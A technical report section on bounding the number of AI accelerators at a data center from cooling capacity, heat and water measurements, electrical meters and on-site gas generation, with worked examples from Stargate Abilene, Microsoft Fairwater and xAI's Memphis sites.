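Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained a site's true capacity. Where it had only an indirect reference, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Further analysis suggested that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

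These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. The maximum error was larger before the adjustment. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the prediction, depending on the water and air temperatures at which the equipment runs, though Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

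Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent. For xAI's Colossus, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

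### When the equipment is misread

The largest known error came from confusing two types of equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin has rows of big round fans, and Epoch AI first analyzed them with its cooling tower model. It got 1.5 gigawatts, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water and release much less heat per fan.

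Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the site's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the first result, based on permits, company disclosures and other evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, the site sends hot water through a closed loop to cooling fins on each side, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it. These figures work out to about 2 megawatts of IT power per fan, whereas Epoch AI's model assigns 15 megawatts of cooling to each of Omaha's slightly smaller fans.

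In this case, the floor area was a reason to doubt the 1.5-gigawatt figure. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) gives the three buildings a combined area of 1.2 million square feet. At 1.5 gigawatts, they would average more than 13 kilowatts per square meter, including corridors and offices, compared with about 3 at the current estimate. Mistaking cooling towers for dry coolers, the opposite error, would be worse for a verifier, because it could set the upper bound several times too low and the result would still look reasonable for the size of the building.

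Some buildings have no cooling units to count. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI excludes them from its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as chips and racks draw more power in the same space.

If a building cools its servers with outside air, an inspector can use the area of the openings in its walls to calculate the most heat it can release. Each cubic meter per second of air that warms by 12°C removes about 14.5 kilowatts. Removing 100 megawatts therefore takes 6,900 cubic meters of air per second, which at a speed of 2.5 meters per second needs about 2,800 square meters of openings. The operator could allow the air to get hotter or install stronger fans, so an upper bound must assume the highest temperature rise and air speed that the equipment can tolerate.

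### From an estimate to an upper bound

Suppose the cooling equipment at the example site gives a best estimate of 130 megawatts of IT power. An upper bound has to allow for chips that draw less than their rated power and for cooling units that release more heat than the model predicts:

| Assumption | IT power | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, chips at rated power | 130 MW | 89,500 |
| Same capacity, chips capped at 500 W | 130 MW | 157,000 |
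| Capacity 1.4 times the estimate, capped chips | 182 MW | 220,000 |
| Capacity twice the estimate, capped chips | 260 MW | 315,000 |

The choice between the last two rows depends on how much risk the verifier accepts. If 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 and the rest are equally likely to be too high or too low, the true value exceeds 1.4 times the estimate at one site in ten. If the ratio of true to estimated values also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it exceeds 1.8 at about one site in a hundred. A factor of 2 covers nearly all sites under these assumptions and matches the largest error the product specifications suggest.

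Neither factor would have corrected a mistake as large as the one at Fairwater. The error estimates apply only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. A verifier who is unsure which type of equipment a site uses should assume the type with the highest capacity.

Spare units also add capacity. Operators install more cooling than they need so the site can keep running during repairs. If a site needs ten units and has twelve, it can release 20 percent more heat whenever all twelve work. An image doesn't show which units are spares, so the verifier should count every one. Epoch AI's formula already does this. But some of the reference values Epoch AI used to adjust its model were estimates of IT power, and a site with spare cooling has less IT power than its cooling could support. The adjusted model may therefore leave out some of the spare capacity, which is another reason to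 prefer the factor of 2.

Chillers and dry coolers arrive in factory-built units, so a site with vacant concrete pads and connected pipes could quickly outgrow this upper bound.

### Measuring heat in the pipes

An inspector with access to the site can measure the heat directly. Water carries heat away at a rate of

*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*

*Q* is the heat flow in watts, *m* is the mass of water passing each second, *c* is the heat capacity of water, about 4,190 joules per kilogram per degree, and Δ*T* is how much warmer the water is when it leaves the halls than when it returns. A flow of 1,000 kilograms per second that warms by 10 degrees carries about 42 megawatts, roughly the heat that 29,000 H100s release at rated power.

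The heat can be measured without cutting into the pipes. An ultrasonic meter clamped to the outside sends sound pulses with and against the flow, and the difference in travel time gives the speed of the water. Temperature sensors can sit in existing pockets in the pipe wall. If the flow reading is off by 1 percent and the temperature difference by 0.1 degrees out of 10, the combined error is about 1.4 percent. At 42 megawatts, that is 0.6 megawatts, or roughly 400 H100s at rated power. If the water warms by only 5 degrees, the same temperature error doubles from 1 to 2 percent of the difference.

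Many cooling circuits contain antifreeze, which lowers the coolant's heat capacity by several percent. A verifier who assumes pure water will overestimate the heat, which is safe for an upper bound but could lead to a false accusation against an honest operator. The verifier can avoid this error by testing a sample of the coolant.

The best place for the sensors is usually on the pipes between the data halls and the cooling plant. A reading there leaves out the electricity used by the chillers and outdoor fans, so the verifier doesn't have to estimate the PUE to subtract it. On the far side of a water-cooled chiller, the water also carries heat from the compressors, which might add a fifth to the reading.

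Heat measurements are somewhat less accurate than a good electricity meter, but they can reveal power that bypasses the meter. At a site with 100 megawatts of metered power, an error of 1.4 percent would hide about 1,000 H100s at rated power. The hypothetical 36-megawatt unmetered feeder from the previous section would, at full load, produce far more heat than that error could hide. Some sites store chilled water in tanks and release the heat hours later, so the verifier should compare total heat with total electricity over several days.

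### Water consumption

If a site uses cooling towers, its water bills also help show how much heat it releases. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower evaporates about 1.5 cubic meters of water for each megawatt-hour of heat it removes this way. If a site evaporates 3,000 cubic meters a day, the vapor carries away 2,000 megawatt-hours of heat a day, an average of 83 megawatts.

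The towers also release some heat by warming the air, particularly in cold weather. If evaporation accounts for only 70 percent of the heat, the total in this example is 119 megawatts. Calculating an upper bound on heat therefore requires the lowest credible share for evaporation. That share depends on the weather and how the operator runs the fans.

Water bills also include water that doesn't evaporate. As water evaporates from a cooling tower, salts build up in the water left behind, so the operator regularly drains some of it to prevent scale. Draining might take another 1,000 cubic meters a day at this site, bringing the billed volume to 4,000. A verifier who saw only the bill would have to assume that all the water evaporated, which would raise the upper bound to about 159 megawatts. Measuring the drained water separately would bring the bound back to 119.

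Water use can't be used to estimate the heat from a closed cooling circuit. The main cooling system at Fairwater takes in water only once, when the builders fill it. About 10 percent of the site relies on outside air and uses water only on the hottest days, so even an accurate water bill would give almost no information about the heat from the AI chips.

### Thermal images and other signs of operation

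Infrared cameras measure the radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they can help show whether equipment is running or merely present. Scher and Thiergart propose using infrared satellites to find working data centers, which may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because their chips run constantly.

SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released an image with 3.5-meter pixels of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says distinct heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site were active. The release gives no estimate in megawatts and no comparison with metered power.

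The image probably dates from 2023, although SatVu describes it as near-real-time. According to eoPortal's *Satellite Vu*, the company's first satellite worked only from June to December of that year, and its successors had not yet launched. SatVu told the space news outlet Payload that its images can show when a data center's air conditioning turns on or when a substation starts to give off heat. It was promoting the images to investors who want early news of a site's opening and would need less precision than a verifier counting chips.

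Government satellites provide free thermal images but with much less detail. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported health and air quality team, has explored using Landsat 8 to study heat from the QTS Atlanta 1 data center. The satellite's thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 meters, so a building measuring 200 by 300 meters covers only about six pixels. A row of chillers would blend into the roof and parking lot around it.

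The main problem with thermal images is that most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor and very little as radiation, which better resolution would not solve. If 2,000 square meters of cooling equipment is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, it radiates only about 0.12 megawatts more than they do, even if its fans are releasing 100 megawatts. Surface temperature also depends on sunlight, wind and the material. An analyst would have to calibrate the image against a site with known power before using it to estimate megawatts, and none of these examples includes a published test of that kind. Aircraft and drones can get closer. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but it uses them to determine when a site starts operating and what equipment it has.

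Ordinary satellite photographs can also show whether cooling equipment is running. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI used these smears to date the opening of three buildings at Huawei's Horinger site. In March 2026 it also saw condensed vapor, a sign of active cooling, above some towers at the first building. A second building had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites fan smears and cars parked at the entrances as evidence that two buildings were operating.

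These signs don't show the load on each fan, because a fan may turn at any speed. An idle fan is also poor evidence of an idle hall, because on a cold day a few units may be enough to cool the whole building.

### Rivers, seawater and heat reuse

A count of fans and towers misses heat that leaves by other routes. A site beside a river or lake can pump the water through heat exchangers and return it warmer. Releasing 100 megawatts this way takes 2.4 cubic meters of water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. The visible equipment might be only a pump house and two large pipes, so the verifier has to inspect the shoreline and look for permits to take and discharge water.

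Data centers can also be built in the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, describe several small ones. Microsoft's Project Natick, which sank a sealed capsule off California in 2015, used only 3 percent of its power for cooling. A Chinese company, Highlander, runs a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was drawing 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is planned to reach 24 megawatts. The paper finds that even 100,000 H100-equivalents could be cooled underwater without serious difficulty, but that the constant repairs a large training run needs would be a serious obstacle. It also concludes that satellites would probably not detect the warming above most such sites and that construction and maintenance would be easier to spot.

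Satellites have tracked much larger discharges. Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Ahn and colleagues that used thermal images to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant as far as 100 kilometers. The plant can generate about 5,900 megawatts of electricity, and a plant of that size releases roughly twice that much waste heat, which is more than 50 times the heat from a 200-megawatt data center. It also discharges the heat at one point on the surface.

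Other sites sell their heat to nearby buildings, usually through a district heating network. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), which examines computing for the ATLAS particle physics experiment, reports that heat exchangers can recover 80 percent of the heat from computing equipment. It gives a measure called ERE, which subtracts the exported heat from the site's energy use:

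ERE = PUE − exported heat / IT energy

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 megawatts. If it exports 80 megawatts of heat for reuse, its ERE is 0.4 and its coolers release only the remaining 40 megawatts. A verifier who measured heat only at the coolers would miss two-thirds of the site's heat.

Demand for heating falls in summer, so most operators also install enough coolers to run the whole site without exporting heat. Counting those coolers therefore still gives an upper bound on the number of chips that can run in summer. In winter, the site could run its coolers at full capacity and export heat as well, so the upper bound has to include the capacity of the heating pipes. The heating company normally meters the heat it buys, and an inspector can check its figures by measuring flow and temperature where the pipes cross the site boundary.

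## Combining the limits for one site

A verifier may know a site's transformer ratings, its cooling capacity and its highest metered demand all at once. Each gives an upper bound on the number of accelerators, and the bounds can differ by a factor of two or three. If all of them are correct, the true number can't exceed any of them, so the lowest one counts:

*N* ≤ min(*N*₁, *N*₂, …, *N*ₖ)

The bounds *N*₁ to *N*ₖ come from the different kinds of evidence and must all cover the same site boundary and period. Once a meter record ends, the lowest of the other bounds applies.

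### Why averaging weakens a bound

Suppose the evidence gives upper bounds of 156,000, 88,000 and 54,000 chips. The site can't run more than the minimum, 54,000, though the average is about 99,000. If the verifier then learned that the incoming power lines could support 300,000 chips, the average would rise to about 150,000, even though the operator couldn't run any more chips than before. The minimum would stay at 54,000.

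Averaging suits best estimates, because some are too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel. The usual method gives the more accurate estimates more weight:

*x̂* = Σ(*x*ᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

Here *x*ᵢ is one estimate, σᵢ is its standard error and *x̂* is the combined estimate. An estimate with a 10 percent error counts four times as much as one with a 20 percent error. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) similarly treats a figure calculated from a known number of chips as more reliable but harder to obtain than one inferred from cooling equipment.

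Taking the lowest of several best estimates would be a mistake, because the lowest is probably the one with the largest downward error. If six independent estimates each have a standard error of 15 percent, the lowest will be about 19 percent too low on average.

Upper bounds carry a milder form of this risk, since any real bound has some chance of being too low. If three bounds each have a 5 percent chance of being too low and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent, a verifier should set each bound high enough that its own risk is below 1.7 percent.

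### Independent and shared errors

Errors are independent when they have separate causes. A misread transformer nameplate is unrelated to a miscounted row of fans or a wrong ratio in the utility's records, so it would be a coincidence if all three pushed the count in the same direction.

The verifier converts all three limits into chips by dividing by the same assumed power per chip. If the chips run on 70 percent of that power, every bound should be 43 percent higher, and comparing the bounds won't reveal the error because it affects them all equally. The two electrical limits also depend on the same assumed PUE, which the cooling limit doesn't need because it applies to IT power.

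Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging too. If *k* estimates have the same standard error σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / *k*)

Six independent estimates with errors of 20 percent give an average with an error of about 8 percent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the error of the average is about 15 percent, and adding more estimates with the same correlation cannot reduce it below 14 percent.

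An analyst can also create a shared error by using one estimate to produce another. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip at a site from its figures on which companies own which chips, but its figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centers. If it used those figures to check the same data centers, the results would agree even if the original analysis was wrong. It therefore uses only the parts of the ownership data that come from other sources.

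### A worked example

In this invented example, a site's operator declares 40,000 H100s. The site has two 100 MVA transformers, which can deliver 190 megawatts in total at a power factor of 0.95, and a cooling plant that can release 90 megawatts of heat. All the site's power comes through one meter, which has recorded a peak demand of 66 megawatts.

At rated draw, the conversion formula gives 1.744 kilowatts of facility power per H100. The cooling limit uses IT power instead, which is 1.454 kilowatts per H100. The table also shows the results if each chip and its share of the other equipment draw 70 percent of their rated power.

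| Limit | Power | H100s at rated draw | H100s at 70 percent of rated draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both transformers | 190 MW | 109,000 | 156,000 |
| One transformer | 95 MW | 54,000 | 78,000 |
| Cooling plant | 90 MW of heat | 62,000 | 88,000 |
| Highest metered demand | 66 MW | 38,000 | 54,000 |

The row for one transformer is an upper bound only if the verifier has locked the other out of use.

Dividing the metered power by the chips' rated draw gives a limit of 38,000 chips, below the declared 40,000. The operator might have overstated the number of chips or switched some off during the peak, but more likely the chips draw less than their rated power. If all 40,000 were running, they used at most 1.65 kilowatts each, or 95 percent of the rated figure. Rated draw is therefore the wrong divisor for an upper bound.

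Seventy percent is a more cautious assumption. It is slightly below the 76 percent of rated server power that Newkirk and colleagues measured in the training run that drew the most power. It is also the middle of Epoch AI's range for large AI data centers, which typically consume 60 to 80 percent of capacity on average. That average includes idle time and maintenance, however, so it doesn't establish how little power a working chip can use.

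At 70 percent, the lowest bound is 54,000 chips, and the verifier can't rule out 14,000 undeclared ones. Changing the draw per chip raised all the limits by the same proportion and left their order unchanged, so a verifier can compare the limits in megawatts before deciding how much power a chip needs. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling plant supports 108 megawatts of facility power, compared with 190 for the transformers and 66 on the meter. Better information about the transformers or cooling plant would lower the bound only if it brought one of their limits below 66 megawatts. If the cooling figure came from a satellite image and the true capacity were twice as high, the bound would still be 54,000 chips.

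### Adding separate meters

The verifier can lower the limit of 14,000 undeclared H100s by metering the declared machines separately. Suppose the meters show that the declared machines drew 90 percent of their rated power during the peak. That is 52.3 megawatts of IT power, or 62.8 megawatts with cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.2. This leaves 3.2 of the 66 megawatts, enough to run about 2,600 undeclared H100s at 70 percent of rated power.

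Before adding these meters, the verifier had to allow for the possibility that the declared machines drew only 48.8 megawatts, or 70 percent of their rated power. That left 17.2 megawatts that could have powered undeclared chips. The new readings show that the declared machines were using 14 of those 17.2 megawatts.

| Evidence, added in order | Upper bound on all H100s | Undeclared H100s not excluded |
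|---|---|---|
| Transformer ratings | 156,000 | 116,000 |
| Cooling capacity | 88,000 | 48,000 |
| Highest metered demand | 54,000 | 14,000 |
| Separate meters on the declared machines | 42,600 | 2,600 |

Separate metering made the largest proportional reduction, ruling out about four-fifths of the undeclared chips still possible under the earlier evidence. The cooling figure ruled out more chips, 68,000, but the site meter made it unnecessary, and the last two rows would be the same without the cooling figure. Separate metering also depends on the site meter. If the verifier had only the separate readings and the cooling limit, the site could still run about 37,000 undeclared chips.

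The figure of 2,600 is sensitive to the PUE, because the separate meters measure only IT power. If the PUE during the peak was 1.09 instead of 1.2, the declared machines and their cooling used only 57 megawatts, and the remaining 9 megawatts could have run about 8,100 undeclared chips. A meter on the cooling plant's electricity supply would remove most of this uncertainty. Errors in the electricity readings matter less. If the site meter and the separate meters were both off by 0.8 percent in the operator's favor, the bound would rise by just over 800 chips.

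An operator could also cap the undeclared chips at 500 watts each. With that cap, low overheads and a PUE of 1.09, the site meter alone would leave room for about 33,000 undeclared H100s, and separate meters would reduce that to about 9,900. The limit depends heavily on what the verifier assumes about the hidden chips, but separate metering rules out most of them with or without the cap.

The readings must cover more than the peak. Suppose that at night the whole site draws 50 megawatts and the declared machines, with their cooling, account for 40. The other 10 megawatts could run about 8,200 undeclared chips at 70 percent of rated draw, more than three times as many as could run at the peak. The verifier should subtract the declared draw from the site total in every interval and use the largest difference.

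### The evidence for Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight data-center buildings in Texas, built by Crusoe. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, from direct reports and its own models, that ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147 megawatts. Its methodology doesn't give a separate value for each source.

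Public documents about the site give several figures for comparison. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives 1.2 gigawatts for the whole campus, 206 megawatts of capacity due in 2025, and up to 50,000 GB200 chips per building. Crusoe (2025) also announced 1.2 gigawatts in total, with more than 200 megawatts for the first two buildings. Mortenson, the contractor that built the substations, describes one of 200 megawatts and another of 1 gigawatt in *Abilene Data Center Development*.

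The site also has a gas power plant. Crusoe's report gives its capacity as 350 megawatts, Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* takes 360 from permit documents, and the construction magazine ENR reports 340.

The table converts these figures to facility power per building. The converted values are recalculations, not Epoch AI's six estimates. The rows for the first phase and the chips use Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4.

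| Evidence | Published figure | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's total for the campus | 1.2 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Developer's figure for the first phase | 206 MW for two buildings | 144 MW, if the figure is IT power |
| Number of chips | up to 50,000 per building | 146 MW |
| Substations | 200 MW and 1 GW | 150 MW |
| Gas plant | 340 to 360 MW | 170 to 180 MW, if sized for two buildings |

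### Why the figures differ

Some of the differences come from what each figure measures. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), companies have varied in whether they announce IT power or facility power as the capacity of Stargate sites. Crusoe's figure of 206 megawatts works out to 103 megawatts per building, while its figure of 1.2 gigawatts works out to 150 megawatts per building. The two are consistent if 103 megawatts is IT power and 150 is facility power. In that case, an analyst who mistook 103 megawatts for facility power would underestimate the building's capacity by about 30 percent.

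The choice of PUE also matters. Crusoe says it designs its data centers for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, which would put facility power between 124 and 134 megawatts per building, below all six of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's figure of 147 megawatts implies a peak PUE of 1.43, which is plausible for air-cooled chillers in hot Texas summers. Epoch AI uses the same ratio for another Stargate site just across the county line, converting 1.4 gigawatts of IT power into about 2 gigawatts of facility power. Both ratios may rest on the same judgment about the climate and cooling, so the second is weak support for the first.

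The chip count is also ambiguous. Crusoe writes that each building can run up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips. Taken literally, that is 3.6 million chips per building, which would need more than 6 gigawatts. A GB200 can also mean a module with two GPUs, so the number could be 100,000 GPUs. At 1,200 watts per GPU and Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for the other computing equipment, 100,000 GPUs would need 209 megawatts of IT power, about twice Crusoe's figure. Fifty thousand would need 104 megawatts, almost exactly Crusoe's figure. Epoch AI says that industry sources usually mean single GPUs by such phrases.

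The substation figure may leave out the capacity of a spare transformer. Mortenson says the larger substation has five main transformers and that its design includes a spare kept in service. If the spare is one of the five and the other four can carry the full gigawatt, all five together could carry 1.25 gigawatts. The two substations could then supply 181 megawatts per building instead of 150. The gas plant may also have spare capacity to cover turbine failures, and the assumption that Crusoe sized it for two buildings could be wrong.

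The cooling evidence comes from rows of chillers with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identified in satellite images. Estimates from such evidence typically fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in four cases out of five. If the true value is 147 megawatts, that range runs from 105 to 206 megawatts, so uncertainty in the cooling estimate could account for the whole spread of the six estimates.

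### How independent the Abilene figures are

The close agreement between 144, 146 and 150 megawatts is weaker evidence than it seems. Crusoe supplied the campus total, the first-phase capacity and the chip count, and the substations' combined rating is probably based on the planned load. An error in the plan, or a later change to it, would affect all these figures.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an Oracle executive said in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 megawatts. That is exactly 103 megawatts per building, the same as Crusoe's figure, but the number may come from the design or the contract rather than a new measurement.

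The chillers are better independent evidence, because an analyst can count the installed units without relying on the plan. A cooling estimate close to 147 megawatts would add more confidence than another company statement, even though the estimate has a wider margin of error. All the figures in the table describe capacity, so none of them shows how much power the buildings are using.

Epoch AI wanted a best estimate, so it reasonably chose a value that fit most of the evidence. The six figures are estimates of one quantity rather than separate limits, so a verifier setting an upper bound can't take the lowest. That figure, 139 megawatts, is below the value Epoch AI considers most trustworthy. Unless the verifier can rule out the highest estimate, the bound has to allow at least 190 megawatts. At 147 megawatts for 50,000 chips, each chip uses 2.94 kilowatts of facility power, so a building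 with 190 megawatts could run about 14,600 more chips, or 117,000 more across the eight buildings.

### How the lowest limit changed during construction

The tightest limit can change as a site grows. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged the first building fully operational and considered the 200-megawatt substation sufficient for the first two. However, two buildings at 147 megawatts each would need 294 megawatts at full capacity, more than the grid connection alone could have supplied if 200 megawatts was its true maximum. By then, the site had five gas turbines in place and five more under construction.

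Cooling soon replaced power as the tighter limit. Mortenson energized the full 1-gigawatt substation by March 10, 2026, using three temporary transformers while it waited for permanent ones. The two substations could then supply 1.2 gigawatts, about four times what the first two buildings needed. In a satellite image from March 24, the third and fourth buildings looked complete, but the sixth still had no chillers. A verifier could have tracked the cooling limit by counting chillers as they arrived.

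## Electricity generated on site

A utility meter records only the electricity a site takes from the grid. Once the site runs its own generators, neither the meter reading nor the rating of the grid connection is an upper bound on the power its chips can use. The limits on heat still hold, but to keep an electrical limit, a verifier has to measure every other power source that feeds the site.

### The balance at the site boundary

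Behind-the-meter generation is electricity produced on the customer's side of the utility meter. With such a source, the facility power at any moment is

facility power = grid import + generation + battery discharge − export

Charging a battery counts as negative discharge. Suppose the 156-megawatt example site takes 56 megawatts from the grid and generates the other 100 with its own turbines. At 0.90 kilowatts per capped H100, a limit calculated from the utility's reading would be about 62,000 chips, but the full supply could run about 173,000. The site uses at least the 56 megawatts it imports, unless it is exporting power or charging batteries.

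A battery shifts energy from one hour to another without generating any. A battery that starts a week with 100 megawatt-hours stored and ends it empty adds only 0.6 megawatts to the week's average power. It can raise the peak much more, since the same battery can deliver 25 megawatts for four hours, enough to run about 28,000 more capped H100s during that time.

Sites may also switch between sources on purpose. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an arrangement in which a data center cuts its load 1 to 5 percent of the time, when the grid is busiest, in exchange for power it could not otherwise get. If the operator covers those hours with generators or batteries, the utility's meter shows a drop while the same chips keep running.

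The simplest replacement for the utility meter is a sealed meter on each generator's output, which can be just as accurate. If the inspectors overlook a generator, its output goes uncounted, so a verifier would also want a record kept by someone other than the operator.

### What each kind of generator leaves to see

| Source | Typical size | Visible signs | Record that could replace the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
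| Gas turbine | 5–50 MW on trailers or derived from aircraft engines; 200–400 MW for the largest | Air intakes, stacks, very hot exhaust | Pipeline gas meter |
| Gas engine | 2–20 MW each, in rows | Engine hall or containers, stacks, radiators | Pipeline gas meter |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW per cabinet | Rows of identical cabinets, no tall stacks | Pipeline gas meter |
| Solar with batteries | About 50 MW per square kilometer of land in full sun | Panels and battery containers | Panel area and sunlight data |
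| Reactor | 1–20 MW (micro), 50–300 MW (small), about 1,000 MW (large) | Reactor building, cooling towers or water intakes | Reactor heat output, fuel inspections |

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust escapes at around 500 degrees Celsius, which makes it far easier to see in a thermal image than cooling equipment. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which yields more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. Developers have favored smaller machines because they can be running sooner. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, from the energy-project tracking firm Cleanview, mentions gas generators on semitrucks and turbines originally designed for aircraft and warships.

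Fuel cells quietly turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit few of the pollutants that air permits regulate, so a verifier may find little about the fuel cells in permit files and would depend more on the gas meter.

Solar panels are the easiest source to put an upper bound on from outside, because a satellite image shows their area and they produce at most about 200 watts per square meter of panel. In a sunny region, they average about a quarter of their peak output. Running a 100-megawatt site on solar day and night would take about 400 megawatts of panels, covering about 8 square kilometers, and around 1,500 megawatt-hours of batteries. An announced solar farm may not supply the data center. Microsoft's 250-megawatt solar project for its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is meant to match the site's gas-fired electricity with carbon-free power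 elsewhere, according to Epoch AI, so it does not count toward the site's electricity supply.

A reactor needs new fuel only every year or two, so there is no daily fuel record. A verifier could measure the heat its coolant carries and count about a third of it as electricity, or examine the used fuel, whose composition shows how much energy it has released. Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer* predicts that the small reactors technology companies are funding won't be commercially viable for a few more years. Until then, the main nuclear case is a data center with a private line from an existing nuclear plant.

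### Counting fuel instead of electricity

Gas usually arrives through a pipeline whose owner meters it for billing. To convert gas into electricity, a verifier needs the plant's heat rate, the fuel energy it burns per kilowatt-hour. American engineers give this in British thermal units (BTU). A perfect generator would need 3,412 BTU per kilowatt-hour, so a heat rate of 9,000 means an efficiency of 38 percent. A cubic foot of pipeline gas holds about 1,037 BTU. A 100-megawatt plant with that heat rate therefore burns

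100,000 kW × 24 h × 9,000 BTU/kWh / 1,037 BTU per cubic foot ≈ 21 million cubic feet a day

In the other direction, the average power from a day's gas is

*P* = *V* × *g* / (24 × *h*)

*V* is the volume of gas in cubic feet, *g* is the energy per cubic foot, *h* is the heat rate and *P* is the power in kilowatts. An upper bound should use the lowest credible heat rate, since a more efficient plant generates more electricity from the same gas. The table applies three heat rates to the daily gas from the example above.

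| Plant | Heat rate (BTU/kWh) | Power | Capped H100s at 0.90 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or worn turbine | 12,000 | 75 MW | 83,000 |
| Efficient simple-cycle turbine or engine | 9,000 | 100 MW | 111,000 |
| Good combined-cycle plant or fuel cell | 6,500 | 138 MW | 154,000 |

A verifier who knows nothing about the plant has to use the last row, which raises the bound by 38 percent over the middle one. Identifying the equipment removes most of that increase. If inspectors can read the turbine's model and know its heat rate to within 5 percent, the bound rises by only about 5 megawatts, or 5,800 capped H100s. Turbines also burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour when they run below full load or in hot weather, but ignoring this overstates the power, so the upper bound still holds.

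A common mistake is to mix two definitions of fuel energy when estimating a plant's output. Gas companies usually bill by the higher heating value, which includes the heat in the exhaust's water vapor, while turbine makers often quote heat rates by the lower heating value, which excludes it. Dividing the billed energy by the quoted heat rate would then overstate the plant's output by about 11 percent. The upper bound would still hold, but an honest operator with a 100-megawatt plant could appear to have 11 megawatts of undeclared load.

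The pipeline meter doesn't measure fuel that arrives by road. Supplying 100 megawatts with liquefied natural gas would take about 25 tanker trucks a day, which cameras at the gate would easily record. A second pipeline is harder to notice once it is buried, so inspectors would have to trace the gas pipes just as they trace the cables.

### xAI's turbines at Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, began using gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, before its grid supply was complete. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, said that the company had no permits for them. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines there, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the remaining 15.

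xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A site boundary drawn at the data center's fence would exclude the plant, so the verifier would have to extend the boundary or meter the line between the plant and the data center.

The NAACP sued over the Southaven plant in April 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the complaint alleges that the plant had at least 27 turbines as of April 7, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, all installed between August and December 2025. The court has made no finding on these figures. Mississippi's regulator had required no permits for the turbines because they were on trailers, so their permitted capacity was zero.

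Thermal images revealed on-site generation better than permit files did. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) describes more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running in Southaven. Simon filmed them with a thermal drone camera nearly two weeks after the federal Environmental Protection Agency repeated in January that such turbines need permits. Several experts examined the images. The footage showed that the turbines were running when filmed, but not how much power they were producing.

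xAI acknowledged 27 turbines in January, but that count was too low by July. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Reuters report on emails between regulators and xAI's representatives, which listed 59 turbines for Colossus 2, most of them in Southaven. If the additional 32 average about 18 megawatts, like those in the complaint, they could supply 587 megawatts, enough for roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 2.9 kilowatts of facility power each. The true figure could be well below that, because turbine sizes vary and some units may be spares.

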